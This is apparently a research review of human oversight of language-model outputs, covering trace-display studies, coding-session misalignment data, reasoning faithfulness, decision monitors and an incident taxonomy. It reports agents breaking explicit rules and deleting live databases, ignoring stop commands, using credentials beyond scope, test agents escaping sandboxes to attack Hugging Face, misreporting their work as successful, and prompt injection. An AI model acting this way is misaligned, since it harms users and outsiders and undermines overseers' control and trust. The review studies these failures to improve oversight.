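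A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and with only 12 people these ranges are wide. The accuracy result is compatible with anything from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so it doesn't establish that the display made no difference. The time saved could also be due to chance. Only the interval for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and only barely. Several of those missed errors may come from the same person, which would make the evidence weaker than the interval suggests.

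With the new display, correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 out of 48. The percentages and average ratings together imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. In this sample, the new display helped people find the same number of errors faster, but it also made them more confident in the agent when they missed one.

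The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

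### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

These participants knew they were there to judge an agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. About 12,200 took place in a code editor and 8,300 at the command line, where the developer types requests in a text window and often delegates larger pieces of work.

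Tang and colleagues counted an episode of misalignment only when a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A language model extracted 29,896 candidates. A second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, such as complaints that the model had invented and attributed to the developer, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

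An episode could have more than one label. In 38.33% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit rule, for example by expanding a small database change into a full migration. In 26.95% it misread the request, and in 22.58% it misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. One developer asked an agent to check that a feature was complete and working, and the agent replied that all ten of its tasks were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column.

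These percentages cover only the errors that developers noticed and mentioned. They leave out assumptions that nobody discovered and bugs that developers fixed without mentioning them. Rule-breaking may top the list partly because people can easily recognise when a rule they wrote has been broken.

The definition also limits what the study can show about agents correcting themselves, because it excludes mistakes that an agent repaired before anyone complained. Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it did so unprompted.

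| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Broke an explicit rule | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreported its work | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% |

Developers objected about once every eight messages in an editor and once every 20 at the command line. Command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes per message, or their users may have noticed fewer of them. Faulty code accounted for a much larger share of the objections in editors, where the developer usually has the code on the screen. That fits the idea that command-line users noticed fewer mistakes, but the agents and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

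Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. Broken rules and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, as faulty code and wrong diagnoses of technical problems became a smaller share. Because episodes became rarer overall, inaccurate self-reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The growth in their share was also not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone, so some of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions in the data.

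Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which a computer can test, more than following a developer's rules or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. The data fit this explanation but don't test it. They also aren't fully independent of the evidence about final reports, because more than a quarter of the sessions come from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used.

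### Whether written reasoning explains the action

A trace often includes reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. If the agent writes that two records share an e-mail address and then deletes one, the shop owner will naturally assume that it deleted the record because of the shared address.

An agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it issued a command. The command can depend on that reasoning, but also on anything else in the context and on computation inside the model that never appears as text. Next-token prediction doesn't require the reasoning to describe that computation accurately.

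*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports evidence that a model can make a decision before it writes any reasoning. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model, could predict whether it would use a tool before the reasoning began. When the researchers altered the internal signal the probes had detected, the reasoning that followed also changed. Some visible reasoning may therefore justify a choice instead of producing it.

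Other researchers put a hint to the answer in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that models that used the hint mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases.

Good evidence also suggests that reasoning can influence actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave small Qwen models pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, and counted how often they moved the file. In pairs where the lock had changed since the start, one model without written reasoning moved the file 17 times when it was locked and four times when it was unlocked. With reasoning, it moved the file four times when it was locked and 37 times when it was unlocked. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with different text, the model's action mostly followed the new text.

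*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found a different result in robot-control models. Changing "grasp" to "release" in a model's reasoning didn't shift the robot's movements in the intended direction, and replacing the reasoning with gibberish affected them more. How much an action depends on the reasoning therefore seems to vary with the model and the task.

The measured size of the gap also depends on the method. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the rate of mismatches between stated and actual decisions varied by a factor of ten, depending on whether the researchers' program guessed the decision from free text or read it from an explicit label. With the label, agents mostly did what they had said. Their failures came earlier, when they drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. However, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes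 three cases in which a model correctly wrote that a direction was blocked and then moved that way.

The written reasoning gives the shop owner a useful clue. If it mentions matching customers by name, she has a good reason to look at the command. She should look even if it mentions e-mail addresses, because the database runs the command, not the explanation.

### Directing attention to consequential decisions

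Most steps in a trace don't need checking. Zhang and colleagues labelled 96 web-agent runs, averaging 12.3 steps each. On average, only 3.1 steps per run, about a quarter, contained information a user would need to verify the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The program HANSEL uses a language model to select the pages that the agent's answer is based on. It then reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters and searches restored. In one example, an agent looked for the cheapest student flat in Detroit but searched in neighbouring Highland Park. The user can see the wrong place name highlighted and correct it on the page.

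Fourteen people each did four tasks with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display that had source links. They gave the right final answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. As in the Microsoft study, the clearest benefit was speed. HANSEL's selection missed about 14% of the pages that people had marked as evidence, and it can't include a page that the agent never visited. A live page may also have changed since the agent saw it.

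In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read an agent's records and point out decisions that a user would want to confirm, such as a change in how an experiment measures success. The model gave the evidence for each decision.

The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method first organises the records without a language model. It splits the trace into pieces, keeps a reference to each piece's source, and groups a user's demand with the agent's actions and response. For a finished software project, it groups conditions, operations and results instead. It then links related groups, and the monitor reads these linked groups in place of the raw record.

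The researchers built three test sets of 100 examples each. In the first, they deleted requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor had to find behaviour that the instructions no longer specified. In the second, they made 500 changes to how programs behaved, each of which passed the project's existing tests. In the third, they cut off real coding sessions just before the user objected to a decision, and the monitor had to find that decision. The table gives scores for locating the right evidence, averaged over eight models, where 1 is perfect.

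| What the monitor had to find | Original records | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the instructions left open | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Changed behaviour that passed existing tests | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| A decision that the user later objected to | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Organising the evidence helped, most of all with changes that the tests had missed. But in the real sessions, even the best models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence only 61% of the time. Scores were lower on longer records, where users most need help. For three models working from the original records of real sessions, the average score fell from 0.67 for the shortest third to 0.42 for the longest.

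Finding the right passage also didn't guarantee that a monitor interpreted it correctly. With the organised evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 instead of 0.46 at locating changed behaviour, but it was no better at describing what had changed.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the program had passed every check of its connection to an outside service because it was reusing a saved response. The review found no live request in the records and flagged the connection to the user as untested. Without the review, Codex hadn't disclosed this. The five chosen cases show how such a review can work, but not how often it would help. The main test measured how well models find decisions, not whether users would read the alerts and act on them.

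### More steps or direct checks of the outcome

The strongest argument for showing an agent's steps is that some errors are obvious when they occur but hard to see afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) makes this case for spreadsheets, where one wrong formula can go unnoticed in a total. It proposes involving the user during the work, so that she can compare each decision with what she expected. Similarly, she can read an agent's rule for matching customers in one line of code, but to catch a mistake in that rule from the finished list, she would have to notice that a customer such as Peter Novak is missing.

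Better displays can make an agent's steps easier to follow. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that participants answered questions more accurately and faster with a visual trace than with the ordinary terminal log. The ten questions covered what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. But participants who were asked about an error had a reason to look for one, while the shop owner has only a message that her list is clean.

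The Microsoft studies support checking outcomes directly. Participants trusted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable, but looking at the shopping cart would have shown that the log entry was false. A direct check also works even if the agent's account is dishonest. The shop owner could compare a copy of the customer table from before the run with the current one and read the names of the 214 missing customers.

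Software tests are outcome checks too, but a test covers only what its author thought of, which is why the 500 changes made by Sun and colleagues all passed the existing tests. A check that the agent designs can repeat the agent's mistake, as when it deletes duplicates by name and then counts duplicate names to check the result. The owner needs at least one check based on her own knowledge of her customers.

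Some outcomes can't be checked without repeating the work. The aquarium savings, for example, are given as a single number, which doesn't show that the agent guessed the youth price. The user needs to see the sources and assumptions behind the answer, but not every click that led to them.

An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by copying the customer list to an outside website to process it. The cleaned table would look correct, and only the record of tool calls would show that the agent had copied the list.

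The shop owner should therefore start by checking the changes to her table and a few customers she knows, then use the trace to explain anything surprising. She should also search the trace for actions that would matter even if the list were correct, such as sending data elsewhere. This takes much less reading than following the whole run. These checks still won't reveal a second customer table that the agent never opened, so she also has to ask what should have changed and didn't.

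## What kinds of harm each way of use makes possible

An error is a mismatch between what the user wanted and what the system wrote or did, while a harm is a loss that somebody suffers. If the shop owner's program contains the wrong matching rule but she never runs it, there is an error and no harm. Harm can also occur without an error, as when a swindler gets a chatbot to write a convincing letter. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, therefore uses separate codes for wrong outputs that hurt the person concerned and for working systems that someone uses against another person.

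Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, call a design feature harmful if it has a negative effect, whether or not its designer intended one.

Collections of incidents often mix harms that happened with harms that could have happened. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts both alleged harms and near misses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates actual harms from potential ones. Of its 487 records, 184 involved a real loss to a real party. In one of the others, researchers showed that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a customer losing any.

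### Three routes to harm

A language model's output can hurt someone in three ways. A person may use the text, a conversation may leave the user with a belief or an attachment, or software may act on the output directly.

| Route | Who is hurt | How fast | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that someone adopts | The user, her clients and readers, or a person the text describes | Usually not until someone uses or publishes it | The text, but not always the decisions based on it |
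| Belief or attachment | Mainly the user and people close to her | From one conversation to many months | A belief can change; an attachment may be painful to end |
| Action by the system | The user, her customers or strangers | Sometimes seconds | Depends on what the action left intact |

Completion mostly involves the first route, though biased writing suggestions can also shift a writer's opinions. Chat adds the second route. An agent can harm people through all three, since it also writes reports and holds conversations.

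### Text that someone adopts

Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to an Australian government department. It contained fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, produced with tools built on GPT-4o. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* as an example of an undetected failure.

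The invented references could do no damage until somebody sent out a report containing them, so the firm had time to look them up. After that, the firm could correct the report, but a correction may not reach everyone who relied on the original.

The person harmed may never have used the model. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. After he complained, the false description disappeared for only three days. Deleting one reply doesn't help much, because the system can write a similar one for the next person who asks.

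A mistake in code can spread further, because it takes effect every time someone runs the code. An agent made by Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions, wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked the people it should have admitted. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Some products publish a model's text before anyone approves it. Before the final of a darts championship had taken place, Apple sent users a notification summary stating that a player had won it. The model only wrote a sentence, as it would in chat, but the product sent it to readers before anyone could stop it.

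### Beliefs and attachments

A false belief can do serious harm quickly. One of Meta's chatbots told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there.

Attachments usually take longer to form. A 14-year-old boy began using Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. According to the account Wang, Zhu and colleagues summarise, he formed an intense romantic attachment to one of the characters over ten months and withdrew from family and friends, although his mother tried to limit his use. He died by suicide in February 2024. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot was "fueling his obsessive attachment". A single case like this cannot establish how much the conversations contributed to a death.

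Ordinary chat can also change where people look for support. In an experiment run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that participants assigned to personal or open-ended topics shifted substantially towards preferring an AI for discussing personal issues. They weren't using a companion app, and the researchers hadn't told the model to give emotional support. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that dependence varied with the topic and with whether people typed or spoke, and that people who already trusted the chatbot became more dependent.

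A changed preference isn't a harm in itself, since some people may have nobody else to talk to. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) looks more directly at well-being. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the users who dropped out, but they didn't assign anyone to use the service, so other changes in people's lives could explain part of the result.

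Other evidence suggests that AI companions aren't unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The same paper cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used manipulative messages, such as guilt trips, when users tried to say goodbye. These messages kept people in the conversation longer. The companies chose to include them, so at least part of the risk comes from the apps' design rather than from chat itself.

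Users can't undo an attachment to an AI companion the way they can undo an edit. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that a change in a companion's behaviour could distress users who had grown used to its affection. A company that suddenly makes a companion colder, perhaps to protect its users, may hurt some of them.

### Actions taken by the system

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a company whose founder was using the agent to build software. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent; it already had access to the live database, and the founder's prohibition was only text in its context.

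The director of alignment at Meta had a similar experience in 2026 with OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. She had told it only to suggest which e-mails to delete. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the agent lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space. It then began deleting her inbox. She sent several commands to stop, but they had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she later said. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails.

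Unlike her, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had no chance to see the deletions happening. An agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Raj reports the founder's account in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. During a routine task, the agent had a problem with its login details, searched for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential for managing web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage, and the hosting company's system didn't ask for confirmation.

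Whether someone can reverse an agent's action depends on what the action leaves intact. A backup in a separate account would have survived the PocketOS deletion. When asked to clear one project's temporary files, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Before an agent starts, designers therefore have to set up a way to undo its actions, for example by making it move files instead of deleting them.

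Most failures are much less severe. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that 90.50% of the breakdowns led to wasted effort and lost trust among developers rather than irreversible damage.

### People who never used the agent

Being able to see and control what an agent does protects only the people who have an interface to it. João Silva, a customer of the shop, can't refuse the command that deletes his record, because the approval prompt goes to the shop owner.

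This kind of harm can be hard to repair, even when the incident is small. An agent exploring a gym's booking system for its user removed another member from a waiting list to find out what it could do. When the user asked it to put the person back, it couldn't restore their place. The other member had no connection with the agent or the request.

In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing affected outsiders on a much larger scale. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each in a computer environment meant to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later read the agents' messages. Some agents had been given an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat through an internal store of software packages. There they noticed agents in other environments. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined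 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face reported that the agents gained access to internal datasets and credentials and moved through several groups of its computers over a weekend. Hugging Face had not started the test and could not have stopped it at the source. A company can replace stolen credentials, but it can't take back information an intruder has copied. Wang, Alam and colleagues note that in September, Australia began investigating how an OpenAI agent had got into official health websites, including one with Medicare statistics.

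*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares 22 incidents involving autonomous agents. In 19 of them, a supposedly isolated environment had an open connection to the outside. At least six involved a task that the agent couldn't complete within its permitted scope. In 13, according to the reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. Google's Gemini, by contrast, stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. A model can therefore limit the harm after a technical barrier has failed, but only if it recognises that it is acting on a real system.

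Outsiders affected by an agent may not know whom to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that sends millions of requests an hour to another company's service. That company can see the traffic slowing its system down, but it can't tell whose agent is responsible.

### Misdirection by untrusted text

An agent can also act against its user because of something it reads. The program adds web pages, e-mails and tool results to the same document that contains the user's request, and the model predicts its next action from the whole document. Markup shows where each piece came from, and training can teach the model to treat instructions in a web page as information instead of orders. But these measures, like a prohibition typed into a prompt, make a wrong action less likely and cannot rule it out.

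In chat, hostile text on a web page might produce a misleading summary. The same text might cause an agent with access to its owner's e-mail to send her customer list to a stranger. The damage depends on the tools and credentials the agent has, so an agent that reads unknown web pages is safer if it can't also reach private data or send messages.

Researchers disagree about how much of the harm so far comes from attackers. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injections. Demonstrated attacks therefore poorly represent how agents have usually caused harm.

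The balance is different in Kumar and colleagues' collection, where 81 records describe a generative system that acted and real harm that occurred. Of these, 44 were attacks observed in the wild and 34 were failures without an adversary. Their records start in 2022, while Wang, Alam and colleagues start in 2025 and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Both collections could undercount attacks, because victims may not notice or report a successful data theft, whereas an emptied database is hard to miss.

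Text can misdirect an agent even when nobody wrote it as an attack. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 test sessions that had ended in harm and reran the model's decision at the harmful step after changing one thing in its context. In 21 sessions, removing third-party text at least halved the rate of harm, although nobody had planned an attack. Old instructions in a shared file could cause harm this way if an agent follows them in the wrong setting.

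### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Many of these cases also appear in the taxonomy that Wang, Zhu and colleagues built to compare failures at different levels of autonomy. They started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from the AIAAIC repository (a public collection of AI incidents and controversies) and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They searched for 98 named products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After they removed duplicates, 950 candidates remained.

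The researchers checked each candidate incident against its news reports and other sources. They excluded 135 because the system didn't meet their definition of an agent, 52 because the system hadn't caused an actual failure or harm, and 68 because the problem didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. This left 695.

To develop the categories, two researchers wrote descriptions of 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar ones. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and arrived at 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time.

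They also coded each incident's autonomy. In a low-autonomy incident, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes. In a high-autonomy incident, the system leads, and the user only delegates, approves or observes. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high.

Both researchers coded 139 incidents independently to test whether they would reach the same answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

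κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 95% of cases and would be expected to agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers reached a kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes, which is good agreement.

The table gives the percentage of low- or high-autonomy incidents that involved each mode. One incident can involve several modes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

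| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During | Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI or what role it has | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| During | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| During | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the system is doing or has done | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
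| During | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| During | Boundary violation | It does more than users understood they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects people or later steps | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
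| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| When wrong | No effective repair | Those affected can't undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
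| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to depend on it for support, judgement or tasks | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents differed most, proportionally, in two categories. "No timely intervention" occurred in six low-autonomy incidents and 54 high-autonomy ones, while unhealthy dependency occurred in 49 low-autonomy incidents and five high-autonomy ones. This fits the way people use these systems. A user who takes part in every exchange can usually object before anything happens, but regular conversation is also enough to form an attachment. When an agent works alone, the user has less time to step in and less interaction that could lead to attachment.

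The contrast also comes partly from the coding rules. High autonomy means the system keeps working between the times the user is involved, which is also when the user is most likely to miss the chance to intervene. Companion chatbots almost automatically count as low autonomy because the user takes part in every turn.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that the counts cover documented failures and don't measure how common each failure is in use. They draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. For example, the table can't show that 22% of failures by autonomous agents leave users too little time to respond.

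### Broad categories and selected reports

All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, and the researchers conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its category. But broad categories tend to appear everywhere in a large collection. If a mode affected only 2% of high-autonomy incidents, the chance that it would be missing from 242 independent incidents would be 0.98²⁴², or less than 1%. The researchers describe the overlap as a property of the taxonomy, not a claim about agents.

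The two levels of autonomy also don't correspond to completion, chat and agents. The low-autonomy group includes an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. The high-autonomy group includes Tesla's Autopilot, which isn't a language model. Some placements are also debatable. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use GitHub Copilot's code suggestions as a high-autonomy example, although a programmer can refuse each one, and Apple's automatic notifications as a low-autonomy example, although nobody approved them.

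The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, they missed roughly 230 in the two collections. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of modes may still be fairly complete. But news reports favour severe and unusual events, and most of the high-autonomy cases come from the later part of 2016 to 2026. A difference between the groups could therefore also reflect newer products or changing news interest.

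Kumar and colleagues show how a selected sample can mislead. Among generative systems that acted, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the records about assistants were researchers' demonstrations and security disclosures, which rarely involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the full registry the same mix of sources, the figures became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. These adjusted figures aren't reliable either, because some of the groups are tiny.

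### Testing the role of the configuration

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on the deployment configuration as well as the model. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the configuration had only allowed the agent to report what it found, he would have received a list instead.

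The argument is convincing for that case, but their incidents don't test it, because they include no systematic comparison of the same model and task under different configurations. Wang, Alam and colleagues ran experiments that come closer. They used AI agents to turn news reports and company accounts into 108 simulated replications of 96 incidents. Each replication had a version with the hazard that the report blamed, and nearly all had a matched control without it. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

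τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where h is the harm, H is the hazard and "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition. In the replication of the Replit incident, the agent has to repair a search function during a code freeze. Running the project's tests is a normal way to check the repair. In the hazardous version, the tests rebuild a table in the live database and erase 1,206 records. In the control, they use a temporary database. Current models erased the live records in about half of the hazardous sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

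Across all replications, five recent models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%.

These figures support the idea that an agent's surroundings matter a great deal, but the choice of model can still matter. The researchers compared five recent models across a deliberately wide range of situations, which makes the models' share of the variation small. The older and weaker models they added reproduced 23 of the 51 incidents that none of the five had repeated. The five also differed greatly in sessions with untrusted instructions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caused harm and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm 28% of the time.

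"Replication" is also broader than "configuration", because each replication has its own task, data and hazard. A more direct test changed only a permission rule. In this test, a tool's description changed after the user approved the tool, as can happen when an outside supplier alters it. When the software recorded the approval under the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When it stored a digital fingerprint of the description and checked it at each call, no harm occurred in any of 16 sessions.

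In the Hugging Face replication, 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked in separate environments, and half lacked a key they needed for their task. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When that line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In a separate run with 100 agents, the prompt forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so its rate isn't comparable with the first. The experiment covers only the agents' first step towards coordination, not their escape or the attack.

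All these results come from simulations, mostly with three sessions per model in each condition. Another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records, and only six of its versions matched the earlier ones on whether the incident happened again. Reports also leave out details that a replication has to fill in, so the harm rates don't measure how often a product would fail in ordinary use.

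Wang, Zhu and colleagues go further and say that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails, not whether it fails. Their incidents can't establish this because they don't include sessions in which an approval prompt prevented a failure. In the replications, requiring confirmation from a simulated user eliminated harm for all five models. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, whereas most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Agents using GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, also finished the task less often with confirmation, in 7 of 27 sessions compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

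## How the three ways of use have been compared

The simulated replications could change one setting at a time because the researchers controlled everything else. Outside such tests, other things usually change along with the interface. A programmer who accepted Copilot's suggestions in 2021 and delegates to a coding agent in 2026 also has a much stronger model with different training, gives it bigger tasks and has five more years of practice. If her work now contains fewer mistakes, the new interface or any of these other changes could be the reason.

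### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop owner's completion tool left errors in 30 of 100 tasks in 2021, and her agent leaves them in 10 of 100 in 2026.

| | 2021 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 30 | ? |
| Agent | ? | 10 |

She can't tell from her two numbers how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the switch to an agent. If the 2026 model would also leave 10 errors in a completion tool, the better model explains the whole improvement. If it would leave 30, it helps only when it runs as an agent. If it would leave five, switching to an agent made her results worse, but the better model more than made up for it.

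Tasks, users and deployment configurations change too. With only two versions each of the interface, model, task, user and configuration, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a before-and-after comparison covers two of them. Researchers have tested some of the missing combinations for a few narrow questions, for example by measuring calibration in tuned models with and without a chat template.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

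A better experiment would give similar people the same tasks and the same model, and assign the interface at random. Every participant might get a customer list and be asked to remove the duplicates. The researchers would secretly make the model match customers by name instead of e-mail address. One group would see this rule as a suggested line in a script, a second would get it inside a complete program in a chat reply, and a third would have an agent that uses it.

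Within each group, half of the participants would have to confirm the deletion before it took effect, and for the other half it would happen immediately. The researchers could then separate the effect of how a person sees the work from the effect of who acts on it, though not perfectly, because a chat program that runs its own code is already partly an agent.

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are, so they can calculate the share that participants catch in time. They also need tasks without errors, because a participant who rejects everything would catch every error.

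Such an experiment needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

participants, if each sees one planted error. For catch rates of 50% and 30%, n is about 90, so six groups need about 540 people. That is feasible, since Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for its planted-command study, but it is ten times as many as most of the studies below.

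Realistic conditions make the experiment even more expensive. Errors may be rare in ordinary use, and people are worse at finding rare errors, but if half of the tasks contained one, participants would soon start watching for errors. Using the same model throughout could also bias the comparison, because a model trained to work as an agent may write poor inline suggestions. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several models to learn whether the effect of the interface depends on the model.

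### One interface, four models

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), an early study, kept the interface fixed and varied the model. It collected 1,015 records of people using four models for five tasks: conversation, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. Its framework, HALIE, distinguishes a language model from the system a person uses, which also includes the interface and the software that builds the prompts. HALIE evaluates the process as well as the final output, and the user's own experience as well as an outsider's assessment.

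In the quiz, 342 people answered multiple-choice questions, with a model's help on half of the questions. With an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, participants answered 69% of the assisted questions correctly and sent 1.78 queries per question. With plain GPT-3, they answered 48% correctly and sent 2.66 queries per question. Everyone used the same question box. A comparison of plain GPT-3 in a completion tool with tuned GPT-3 in a chat window could therefore show a gap of 21 percentage points even if the interface made no difference.

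Lee and colleagues also found that the model that did best alone wasn't always the best one to work with. On nutrition questions, a small tuned model had the lowest accuracy alone, but its users tied for the highest. On US foreign policy, plain GPT-3 did best alone and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 did worst, yet people did better with Jurassic-1 than with plain GPT-3. The researchers describe such reversals as a minority of their results, and the question pool had only six questions per subject. Still, the reversals show that a ranking of models by output quality may not hold once people use them.

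Users' impressions could also be misleading. In the crossword task, people rated the large tuned model most helpful for all five puzzles, but it significantly improved the accuracy of their letters in only one. In another puzzle, people with either tuned model did worse than those with the other models. Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident misinformation may have seemed helpful.

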